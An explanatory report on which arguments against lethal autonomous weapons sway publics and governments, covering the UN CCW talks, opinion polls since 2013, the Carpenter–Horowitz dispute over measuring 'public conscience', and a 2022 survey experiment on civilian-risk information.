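# Which Arguments Move Publics and States on Autonomous Weapons

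## The four arguments against autonomous weapons and how their effect is measured

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it. Diplomats usually call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS, and campaigners call it a killer robot. Since 2013, governments have discussed at the United Nations whether to ban or restrict such weapons. Opponents make four main arguments: the weapons will hit the wrong people, nobody will be held responsible for their mistakes, it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill a person, and the weapons will spread and make war more likely. Political scientists have tried to find out which of these arguments change minds by using polls, experiments and studies of what governments say.

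Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without a person choosing them. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, watches a video feed, decides what to strike and fires, even from thousands of kilometres away. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, an autonomous weapon responds to heat, shape, speed or other signals that match a general "target profile", so the user cannot know in advance whom or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, along with some guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. It excludes drones that only fly themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen.

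The US Department of Defense makes much the same distinction. Under its directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions rest on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can find and track targets on their own, but an operator reportedly still makes the final decision to attack. The same hardware is therefore autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the orders, and poll respondents who read "autonomous weapon" may be picturing either kind, or a humanoid robot from a film.

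### The four arguments

The accuracy argument starts from the principle of distinction in international humanitarian law (the law of war), which allows attackers to aim at combatants and military objects but never at civilians. Telling who may be attacked often requires understanding the situation, because a soldier may be trying to surrender and a man with a rifle may be a farmer guarding his animals. Opponents argue that sensors and software cannot make such judgements, and that autonomous weapons will therefore kill people the law protects. The ICRC adds that a person's legal status can change just before a strike, but the user of an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make, over the whole area and period of its operation, would be lawful.

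The usual reply is that this complaint applies only to today's machines. Soldiers get frightened and tired and also kill civilians by mistake, so a machine that made fewer such mistakes would save lives. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, a guide to the UN talks by a former member of the US delegation, reports that several major military powers hesitate to accept new rules partly because the technology could give them an advantage and might reduce civilian harm.

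The accountability argument holds that when an autonomous weapon kills someone unlawfully, no one can fairly be held responsible. We normally blame people for what they chose to do, or for what they could have foreseen and prevented. The commander who activated the weapon did not choose the victim, the programmer wrote the software with no particular battle in mind, and a machine cannot be meaningfully punished. Critics answer that the law can assign responsibility in advance to the people who field the weapon, and governments have drafted language to that effect. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the UN expert group on these weapons, states and individuals remain "at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions, because they cannot transfer responsibility to machines. Opponents reply that assigning blame by rule does not make it fair.

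The dignity argument applies even if an autonomous weapon makes no mistakes. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, objected that "death by algorithm" treats people like pests or objects. His objection rests on the idea that only someone who understands the worth of a life may decide to end it, and software does not. Ariadna Pop (2018) makes the standard objection to this argument in *Autonomous Weapons Systems: A Threat to Human Dignity?*, a post on the ICRC's blog that she wrote as a philosopher and not for the ICRC. If dignity means the capacity to choose, she pointed out, missiles and air strikes destroy it too, so it is unclear why autonomous weapons in particular would violate it. If dignity means the high rank of human beings above other things, death from a virus would also violate it. Pop advised people on all sides to drop the word until they agreed on what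 it meant.

The last argument, proliferation, concerns the behaviour of states rather than individual strikes. Autonomous weapons spare the attacker's own soldiers, so governments may go to war more readily. Once one army has them, its rivals will want them, and in time so will armed groups and others who care little for the law. Sceptics reply that if rivals are going to build the weapons anyway, a state that abstains only weakens itself. They can add that remotely piloted drones also spare soldiers and have also spread, so the worry is hardly specific to autonomy.

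Some of these arguments are contingent, meaning better technology could answer them, and others are not. Accuracy is the clearest contingent case. If a weapon reliably told civilians from fighters, the claim that it would hit the wrong people would be false. But engineering cannot answer every part of this argument, because the ICRC also holds that the law requires humans to assess whether an attack is lawful, and that they cannot delegate this to a machine process. The dignity argument is built so that no technical improvement could answer it. Proliferation depends on politics more than on engineering, and a better weapon would probably make the problem worse, since more armies would want it.

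The accountability objection can be read as contingent on how well the weapons perform or as independent of it. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the AI magazine The Gradient, notes that we would have no reason to worry about robot mistakes if robots never made any, though real ones certainly will. On that reading, the gap in responsibility shrinks as the machines improve. One can also hold that a person must answer for every unlawful death, however rare, and that no improvement short of perfection would meet the objection. A survey question that mentions only "responsibility" does not show which of these views a respondent holds.

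### Public conscience and the talks in Geneva

Public opinion about a weapon usually matters to governments for political reasons. In this debate it can also matter legally because of the Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference. Under the clause, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause also appears in the Geneva Conventions and the expert group's 2025 draft.

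Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation based in New York, used the Martens Clause in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. It argued that large numbers of people find the idea of machines killing without supervision shocking, and that states should take this into account when they work out what the public conscience requires. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* recounts this argument, observes that the evidence for it was anecdotal, and asks how widespread the shock really was. From then on, polls were evidence in a legal dispute. It is less clear how much weight they deserve, because the clause contains no method for measuring public conscience and it is debatable whether its drafters had quick answers to pollsters in mind. The ICRC took up the same question at a meeting on ethics. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, a summary by the Italian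 research centre L'Osservatorio, lists the main objections there as loss of human agency, loss of dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It consists of a framework agreement and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before anyone had used it, and the ICRC cites it as a precedent for autonomous weapons.

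The parties to the convention agreed to take up autonomous weapons in 2013. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records the group's yearly work. Any party may attend, and 80 to 100 governments usually do, along with the ICRC, academics and campaigners. The group drafts text, and the parties decide what to do with it.

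Both the GGE and the parties work by consensus, so a single determined state can keep a sentence out. For example, a majority of states want a legal requirement for "meaningful human control", meaning that people keep real, informed control over decisions to use force. The United States objects that the phrase means different things to different states, and the 2025 draft uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. The consensus rule also let the United States and Russia block the opening of treaty negotiations in November 2026, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

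Much of the pressure for a treaty comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013 and now called Stop Killer Robots. It wants new international law to ensure human control over the use of force, and its members have had to decide which of the four arguments to put first.

### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers write a short scenario, or vignette, and change one element of it. For example, everyone might read about a commander who must strike an insurgent camp and can send either a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one. The control group reads only that, while another group also reads that the autonomous drone is more likely to hit civilians. A computer assigns respondents to the groups at random, so on average the groups are alike in age, politics, attitude to war and everything else, including traits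 the survey doesn't measure. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the added sentence.

The scenario includes a human-operated drone to separate views on autonomy from views on weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explained in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, that a bare question about autonomous weapons mixes the two, because someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too. Researchers call a preference for the human-operated drone baseline aversion when the scenario includes no information about how the two options perform. They then measure how far a given piece of information shifts people from this baseline.

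Studies of this kind often report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the number of people who give it divided by the number who do not. In an invented example, 50 of 100 people in the control group oppose the autonomous drone, so the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. In the group that read the warning, 60 of 100 oppose it, so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 1, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the warning had reduced opposition. Opposition rose from 50 to 60 per cent, although a ratio of 1.5 is easily misread as half as many opponents again. The same ratio corresponds to a smaller change in percentage points when opinion is already lopsided. If 90 per cent of the control group had been opposed, the odds would have risen from 9 to 13.5, and opposition to only about 93 per cent.

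With so few respondents, even a ten-point difference could be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from about 0.86 to 2.6 here. Because it includes 1, which would mean no effect, the researchers would report a null result, or no statistically significant effect. But the interval also includes effects large enough to matter to a campaign. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, it narrows to between 1.26 and 1.79, which excludes 1. A null result is therefore weak evidence unless the study is large enough to exclude all but small effects.

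Even then, people may care about the consideration. If nearly everyone already thinks it is undignified to die by a machine's decision, one more sentence about it will change few answers. Respondents may also have skimmed the sentence or found it badly worded.

Most of these experiments also do not measure everything campaigners would like to know. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues, whose work Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises, varied the information about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Changing the facts of an imagined case in this way measures how much a risk to civilians would matter to people who accept that the risk exists. A campaign message first has to convince people that the risk exists, even though opponents deny it and people may not trust the messenger.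 Charli Carpenter, who had run an earlier poll on these weapons, raised a related complaint in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). She objected that Horowitz had prompted some of his respondents to assume that the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. Their answers are informative, but they reflect those assumptions as much as opinions of the weapons.

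The problem is worse when a study compares arguments with each other. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an article on the "elasticity" of public attitudes, treats accident risk, responsibility and dignity as separate factors within one survey experiment, which is the right design for the question. But a researcher can make a weapon more dangerous by changing a number, while a vignette can at most remind readers of the dignity objection. A larger effect for accident risk may therefore be partly due to the stronger treatment.

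### Analyses of diplomatic statements

Researchers can't randomly assign arguments to governments, so they study states by coding diplomats' statements, such as those made at GGE sessions. They list and define the arguments, then mark which ones occur in each statement. Ideally, two people code the same texts separately and report how often they agree, because a sentence like "humans must answer for decisions over life and death" could go under accountability or dignity. The totals show which states use which arguments and how that changes over the years.

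Stated arguments do not show what moved anyone. A government may oppose a treaty because its army wants the weapons, and its diplomats may find legal reasons afterwards. At the November 2026 conference Russia maintained that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) relays a simpler explanation heard in the corridors, that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The same doubt applies to states that favour a treaty, since a state with no prospect of building such weapons gives up little by invoking human dignity.

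The setting also affects the count. The CCW is part of the law of war, so speakers there have reason to talk about distinction and proportionality whatever their motives, and few delegations would volunteer that they fear falling behind a rival. Better evidence would be a government that changed its position soon after hearing a new argument, or internal papers in which officials weighed one, though outsiders seldom see such papers.

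## Opinion polls since 2013 and the dispute over what they show

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who studies humanitarian campaigns, wanted to check whether Americans were as shocked by the idea of killing machines as Human Rights Watch had claimed. In May 2013, a month after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, she added questions to a regular YouGov online survey of 1,000 American adults.

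### Carpenter's 2013 poll

YouGov matched its respondents to the population on age, gender, race, income, education, politics and military status. Carpenter told them that human controllers pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop". She then asked how they felt about the trend towards using such weapons in war. Millar and Moon's *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the wording.

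Carpenter reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. About 55 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons, including nearly 40 per cent of all respondents who were strongly opposed. Another 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were not sure. A campaign for a global treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to kill had the support of 53 per cent. She also asked people to explain their answers in their own words, and many of the unsure turned out to lean against the weapons. One had "no concrete opinion" but thought them dangerous enough with a human in control.

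Opposition was strongest among active-duty troops. *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), the university's announcement, reported that 73 per cent of them were opposed, as were 63 per cent of veterans and 62 per cent of people with family in the military. Campaigners could use these figures to answer the claim that only people ignorant of war dislike the weapons, but the figures rest on few respondents. Active-duty troops make up roughly one in 200 American adults, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about five. Even 30 would leave a margin of error of about 15 points. There were probably enough veterans to show that they were no keener on the weapons than other people, but not enough to show that they were more opposed.

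Carpenter sorted the written explanations by theme and described the result on the political science blog Good Authority. Three of the four most common themes among opponents were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. One opponent wrote that killing "should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack". Others worried about hackers, malfunctions or a future tyrant turning the weapons on Americans, and a very small number worried about a robot uprising. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Hardly anyone argued, as academic defenders of the weapons often do, that machines might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers.

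These answers are hard to sort into the four arguments. An opponent who says that robots can't reason morally may mean that they will shoot the wrong people, which is the accuracy argument, or that nobody should be killed by the decision of a thing without a conscience, which is close to the dignity argument. Some supporters even cited proliferation, because they wanted the weapons to protect the country in a robot arms race.

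### Killer robots as a label and as science fiction

Critics of the campaign attributed public hostility to the phrase "killer robots", which they called a scare tactic that made people think of *The Terminator*. Carpenter tested this in her poll by varying the wording. Half the respondents read about "robotic weapons" and the other half about "lethal robots". In the question about a treaty, half read about a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons and half about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She reported on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference, and that any difference was within the margin of error.

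With 500 people in each group, a poll like this can miss a difference of up to about six points, so the label may have had a small effect. The test was also mild, because everybody had just read that the weapons would pick targets and fire by themselves, and "lethal robots" probably added little to that. Still, the result counts against the claim that a frightening name had created the opposition. Carpenter's conversations with campaigners suggested that they had chosen the name mainly to attract journalists, and she thought it had worked.

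She returned to the question with her colleague Kevin Young in a 2018 study. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television series, some featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction was fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter reported on Good Authority that neither the order of the questions nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

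Only the heaviest viewers of science fiction were more opposed, however, and they were more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions but not people's viewing habits, so the link between films and opposition may come from something else about the people who watch them. The effect of question order is better evidence, though it concerns a small part of a sample of 1,000. Young and Carpenter concluded that most Americans' unease comes from the weapons themselves.

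### Horowitz's experiment

Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, accepted that Americans disliked autonomous weapons when a pollster asked about them without giving any context, but he wanted to know whether they would still dislike them once politicians and generals argued for them. He ran two survey experiments in 2015 and published them the following year in *Research & Politics*.

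In his first experiment, one group read a description close to Carpenter's and said whether they approved of the United States developing autonomous weapons. In this baseline group, 48 per cent were opposed, 38 per cent in favour and 15 per cent unsure. Four other groups read the same description with two added details. The first was whether the weapons would be used to protect American personnel on ships and bases or to attack, and the second was whether they would be more effective than the alternatives or no more effective. Each group read a different combination, so comparing them shows how much difference each detail makes.

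Horowitz found that support rose significantly when he presented the weapons as more necessary, for example to protect American troops. It also rose when he told people that other countries were developing the weapons, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News on one of his lectures. He concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to argue that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience in the sense of the Martens Clause.

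### Carpenter's objections and Horowitz's reply

Carpenter complained that Horowitz's scenarios were loaded, and on Duck of Minerva she also argued that a pollster who wants to know what people think should not prompt them at all. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to protest if she had asked respondents to imagine weapons that went haywire or slaughtered civilians. His scenarios all mentioned possible advantages of the weapons, but none mentioned the drawbacks her own respondents had raised, such as civilian deaths or a greater likelihood of war.

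She supported this with research on other weapons. Sarah Kreps found that American support for drone strikes fell when pollsters stopped telling people that the strikes were legal and effective, and fell further when the questions mentioned civilian casualties. Carpenter also cited experiments on nuclear weapons, in which people's willingness to use them depended heavily on how many civilians would die. She said that an earlier, better-known nuclear study had not measured this, but a reader pointed out in the comments that it had included a scenario in which a nuclear strike killed 25,000 civilians and a conventional one killed 100. In that scenario, 39 per cent of respondents still preferred the nuclear strike because it was more likely to destroy the target.

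Her other objection concerned the word "conscience", which she took to mean what people consider right, as opposed to what they would tolerate for some advantage. On that view, an experiment that offers people safer troops in exchange for accepting the weapons measures what would lead them to set their conscience aside. She compared it to asking people whether they would accept torture if a bomb were ticking and torture were certain to work. Some say yes, but this does not show that they have no moral objection to torture.

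Horowitz replied that he had tested whether context changes opinion, and found that it does, but had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He argued that most people know little about autonomous weapons, so an answer to a bare question may be a passing reaction, and that in a real debate people would hear from governments and campaigners before deciding. He denied that the experiment was biased, noting that some groups had read that the weapons were no more effective than other options. He had left out a version in which the weapons were worse because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he strongly suspected that such a version would increase opposition. In a longer version of the reply, also on Duck of Minerva, he added that nothing in the Martens Clause limits conscience to moral rules that ignore consequences, and that some people think it moral to choose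 whatever saves the most lives.

Carpenter replied in the comments that she did not object to survey experiments in general, only to drawing any conclusion about the public conscience from this one.

Millar and Moon, who specialise in robot ethics, agreed with her that the scenarios were one-sided, but they also worried that people's answers would reflect their views on something other than the weapons. Many people would have an opinion if asked whether the government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism, although few know what a phased cyclotron is. They would really be answering a question about terrorism. Similarly, answers to a question about weapons that protect American sailors may mostly reflect feelings about the sailors. Millar and Moon thought it fairer to tell people that the weapons were more effective than all the alternatives, because that at least describes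 the weapons. But both they and Horowitz acknowledged that people who know nothing about autonomous weapons may answer a bare question by drawing on scenes from films.

Both sides cited the results in support of their views. Carpenter pointed out that 50 per cent of Horowitz's respondents remained opposed even after he had asked them to assume that the weapons were necessary and effective. Opposition had not fallen from the baseline, which was 48 per cent. If it stayed at about half while support rose, the extra supporters must have come mainly from the 15 per cent who were unsure. In that case Carpenter was right that the core of the opposition held, and Horowitz was right that a government could gain support by talking about the safety of its troops.

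Horowitz's experiment is weak evidence on the legal question for the reason Carpenter gave, and Horowitz himself claimed only that nobody should be too confident about what the public conscience dictates. The experiment is better evidence on persuasion, because he varied what people heard and compared their answers. But he tested arguments for the weapons, and neither he nor Carpenter had tested whether any of the four arguments against them makes people more opposed.

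### The Ipsos polls

From 2017 the campaign had its own international poll results. The market research company Ipsos told respondents that lethal autonomous weapons, unlike today's drones, would select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war.

| Fieldwork | Countries | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
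| November–December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 62% | 21% | 17% |

The 2017 and 2018 figures come from Human Rights Watch, and those for 2020 come from a later release by the same organisation. Ipsos's *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) puts opposition in the 2020 poll at 61 per cent, which is too close to the Human Rights Watch figure for the difference to matter.

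After the 2018 poll, Human Rights Watch said that public sentiment was hardening. Average opposition rose by five points, and the three countries that joined the poll that year do not explain the rise, because opposition in them also averaged about 61 per cent. But Human Rights Watch noted that Ipsos had slightly revised the question, while Ipsos later said that it had used the same text every time. Some of the national changes are suspiciously large. In under two years, opposition rose by 24 points in China and fell by 10 in Russia. Opinions on a subject that few people think about may really be that unstable, or the samples and translations may have changed. Average opposition did not change from 2018 to 2020, so the evidence for hardening comes from only one interval between polls.

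The level of opposition is more impressive than the trend. In 2020 majorities opposed autonomous weapons even in states that were developing them, including 58 per cent in Russia, 55 per cent in the United States and 53 per cent in both China and Israel, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*. India was the exception, with 56 per cent in favour. The samples in India, China, Russia and several other countries were richer, better educated and more urban than the rest of the population, so the figures there describe the connected middle class.

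Ipsos also asked the opponents which of a list of concerns they shared. In the 2018 results, which Ipsos released in January 2019, 66 per cent chose the statement that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". The weapons' being "unaccountable" concerned 54 per cent, technical failures 45 per cent, illegality 21 per cent and expense 10 per cent. In 2020, 66 per cent again chose the moral line and 53 per cent chose "unaccountable".

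The ranking varied by country. In Argentina and Mexico, about three-quarters of opponents chose "unaccountable", and fewer than six in ten chose the argument about a moral line. Concern about technical failures ranged from 17 per cent of opponents in Turkey to 72 per cent in Peru.

### Polls since 2021

The closest thing to a fourth round is a survey that Ipsos ran in September and October 2024 for Lex International, a fund that supports work on rules for autonomous weapons. Ipsos' announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), reports interviews with 20,025 adults on the same online platform but gives no percentages to compare with the earlier ones. Other recent pollsters have asked different questions, and the answers depend a good deal on the question asked.

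Americans' answers seem to depend on whether the question is about using autonomous weapons or developing them. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup poll that asked about developing them. The American results from four surveys are as follows.

| Date | What people judged | Opposed | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, Carpenter | The trend towards using the weapons in war | 55% | 26% |
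| 2015, Horowitz's baseline | The United States developing them | 48% | 38% |
| 2018, Ipsos | Their use in war | 52% | 24% |
| 2025, Gallup | The United States developing them | 48% | 39% |

The two questions about development, asked ten years apart, produced almost identical answers, as did the two about use. The samples differ in quality, and Horowitz's was a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit. Even so, these polls show little sign that American opinion has shifted since 2013, despite the arrival of AI in everyday life and autonomous drones in Ukraine. People who oppose the use of a weapon may still want their country to have it, or at least to know how to build it.

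That distinction also appears in Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a February poll of 1,976 American adults. Only 21 per cent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, but 49 per cent wanted it to research them without deploying them, and 13 per cent opposed even research.

Small changes in phrasing matter too. In March 2026 Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, while the Pentagon was in dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) shows 73 per cent in favour of requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill. In the same survey only 57 per cent rejected ever allowing AI weapons to decide on their own to take a life, and 29 per cent accepted it. The two questions are nearly equivalent, but it is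 easier to agree to a safeguard than to rule something out for ever.

Questions about policy produce higher figures again. In October 2019, YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their government should work towards an international ban, and 73 per cent said yes (Human Rights Watch 2019).

The most permissive answers came from a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports how appropriate respondents found six military uses of AI, on a scale from one to seven. An AI-controlled defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, but its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Germany's average was above the middle, although 72 per cent of Germans had opposed autonomous weapons in the 2018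 Ipsos poll. The survey's description of the system probably explains much of the gap, because it presents the weapon as a defence and its targets as enemy units on a battlefield, and doesn't bring civilians to mind.

### Why ticked reasons do not show what persuades

The Ipsos results do not show that the moral argument is the best one for campaigners, even though more opponents chose it than any other. This is partly because of the options on the list. Ipsos offered no option about civilian deaths, although civilians were among the most common themes when Carpenter let people answer in their own words, and none about arms races. The accuracy argument appeared only as "technical failures", which could equally mean a weapon that breaks down. The moral statement was easy for opponents to choose because it nearly repeated the opinion they had just given.

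People could also choose several items, and opponents chose about two on average. Human Rights Watch described the question as asking what concerned people "the most", but Ipsos asked only which of the listed things concerned them. Someone who chose both the moral line and technical failures might or might not still object if the weapons worked reliably. The same problem is clearer in Morning Consult's February poll, in which 79 per cent agreed that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force and 75 per cent agreed that AI is not yet reliable enough to be trusted with such decisions. At least 54 per cent must therefore have agreed with both, although "always" rules out letting any machine decide and "not yet" allows that a more reliable one could.

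Such answers may also not show what actually moved people, who often react first and look for reasons afterwards, and can then choose respectable ones from a list. Horowitz raised a similar objection to the written answers in Carpenter's survey, arguing that moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to put into words.

Ipsos asked only opponents of the weapons about their concerns, so even honest and complete answers would not show what might persuade everyone else, whom a campaign needs to win over. Suppose that 60 people in 100 oppose the weapons, and that 45 of them say the weapons cross a moral line while ten cite civilian deaths. The moral argument might persuade only one of the remaining 40, most of whom have already heard it and dismissed it, while evidence about civilian deaths might persuade eight. The poll would then have ranked the two arguments in the wrong order. Only a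 survey experiment can reveal such a mistake.

Horowitz ended his reply to Carpenter by suggesting that the next step could be experiments testing moral, humanitarian and military arguments on both sides, including outside the United States. An experiment on accuracy, accountability and dignity followed in 2022.

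## A 2022 experiment on accuracy, accountability and dignity

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka ran the experiment on 999 Americans between 7 and 9 June 2022. Smetana heads the Peace Research Center Prague, Vranka is a researcher there, and Rosendorf was a doctoral student at Charles University. Their article, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, appeared in *Security Studies* in September 2023. The title refers to a finding from psychology that people often prefer a human expert's judgement to a computer's even when the computer is more accurate.

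The three had already studied how people judge a military strike that kills civilians as the weapon becomes more autonomous. In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2022) examined whether people approved of the strike, how ethical they found it and whom they blamed for the deaths, according to PRCP's announcement of the article. A study like that can show that autonomy changes people's view of a strike, but it can't show much about what bothers them. For the new experiment, the researchers described the same two drones to everybody and varied what people learned about the drones' mistakes and who would answer for them.

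### The scenario and the five groups

Participants read that their country had joined a UN-mandated multinational force to end the insurgency of the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force had intelligence about a suspected training camp in a nearby village, and its commander was deciding whether to attack the camp with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. A pilot would choose the target for the remote-controlled drone, and a computer program would choose it for the autonomous one.

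Both drones would keep the UN troops out of danger, so participants had no reason to choose the autonomous one to protect soldiers, which had been its main appeal in Horowitz's experiment. But all participants also read that the attackers might mistake civilians for targets and kill them.

A computer then assigned the participants at random to five groups. The control group read nothing more. The other four groups read the percentage risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents, presented as data from previous operations. The "equal risk" group read that the risk was the same for both drones, the "unequal risk" group that it was modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone, and the "highly unequal risk" group that it was substantially higher. The remaining group read the equal-risk text and was also told that officers in the chain of command had a duty to keep such risks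 low and would have to answer for any unlawful killing of civilians.

The researchers kept the percentages low because readers might think a strike with a high chance of killing civilians was indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out. They based the numbers partly on the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of American drone strikes, which suggest that about one in eight of the dead were civilians.

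Participants then said which drone the commander should use. They could answer "neither", but the survey required those who did to pick a drone anyway. It also asked participants to explain their choice in their own words and to recall the percentage they had read. The researchers' main analysis included people who got the percentage wrong, because those who fail such a check in one group may differ from those who fail it in another, so removing them could make the groups less alike.

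### Converting the odds ratios into percentages

Only 7 per cent of the control group chose the autonomous drone. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports the other main results as odds ratios. The ratio was 2.01 for the equal-risk group compared with the control group, 10.24 for unequal compared with equal risk, and 1.24 for highly unequal compared with unequal risk. The last ratio was not statistically significant.

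Converting the odds ratios to percentages starts with the control group. If 7 per cent of that group chose the autonomous drone, the odds were 7 divided by 93, or about 0.075. Multiplying by 2.01 gives odds of 0.151 for the equal-risk group. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the percentage, in this case 0.151 divided by 1.151, or about 13 per cent. Multiplying 0.151 by 10.24 gives odds of 1.55, or about 61 per cent, for the unequal-risk group. Multiplying again by 1.24 gives odds of 1.92, or about 66 per cent, for the highly unequal one.

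These percentages are slightly off because 7 per cent is a rounded figure, but the group sizes can be used to work out more accurate ones. The control group had 216 members, and the number of people in each comparison gives the size of the other groups. Only one set of whole-number counts fits both the group sizes and the published ratios. These counts also reproduce the article's p-values (the probability of a difference at least that large if the text had no effect), so they are almost certainly right.

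| Group | What readers learned about the risk to civilians | People | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No figures | 216 | 16 (7%) |
| Equal risk | The same for both drones | 202 | 28 (14%) |
| Equal risk, officers accountable | The same for both drones, and officers would answer for unlawful deaths | 189 | 31 (16%) |
| Unequal risk | Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 188 | 117 (62%) |
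| Highly unequal risk | Substantially higher for the remote-controlled drone | 204 | 137 (67%) |

The share choosing the autonomous drone rose from 14 to 62 per cent, about a four-and-a-half-fold increase. That is a very large effect for changing one number in a short text. The odds ratio, 10.24, is larger than the increase in the share because it compares odds. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 40 to 57 percentage points, and the researchers report that the result held up in their checks.

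The evidence for an effect of the equal-risk text is much weaker. The researchers suggest that support doubled because some people assume the autonomous drone makes more mistakes unless told otherwise. That is plausible, but the increase amounts to about a dozen people. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded those who had misremembered the percentage, or when they weighted the sample to match the American population.

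### What accuracy explains and what it overrides

In the equal-risk group, 86 per cent still wanted the human pilot. If people objected to autonomous weapons only because they expected them to hit more civilians, this group should have had no preference and, since its members had to choose one, split about evenly. So either they didn't believe the figures or they had some objection to the machine besides the number of mistakes.

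Several explanations are possible. People may think it wrong for a program to decide whom to kill. They may doubt that the autonomous drone would destroy the camp. They may also mind a machine's mistakes more than a person's, even when both make the same number, as other psychology experiments have found.

Yet the aversion gave way easily. When the pilot's drone was modestly more dangerous to civilians, most people chose the autonomous one. Because the survey made everyone pick a drone, a slight preference for the pilot counted the same as a horror of killing machines, and many of the 86 per cent probably had only a slight preference. Accuracy can therefore override the aversion for about half of the sample without being its main cause. The researchers likewise note that the shift does not establish that fear of accidents is the sole or primary reason for the aversion.

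To measure that fear, the researchers gave the control group's scenario to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for targets. The estimates averaged about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. Both are far above the share of civilians among the dead in the records that the researchers used as a guide. Most people who saw the figures in the main experiment therefore probably found both drones better at telling civilians from fighters than they had expected.

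People who thought the autonomous drone relatively safer were more likely to choose it. For each percentage point in its favour, the odds of choosing it rose by a factor of 1.036. The average belief was that the autonomous drone was 18 points worse, so moving from that belief to the belief that the drones were equally risky would almost double the odds (1.036^18 ≈ 1.9). The equal-risk text in the main experiment also doubled them. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the surveys used different people and methods, and people who dislike the autonomous drone may exaggerate its errors. But both results suggest that doubts about the autonomous drone's accuracy explain only a few percentage points of the baseline aversion.

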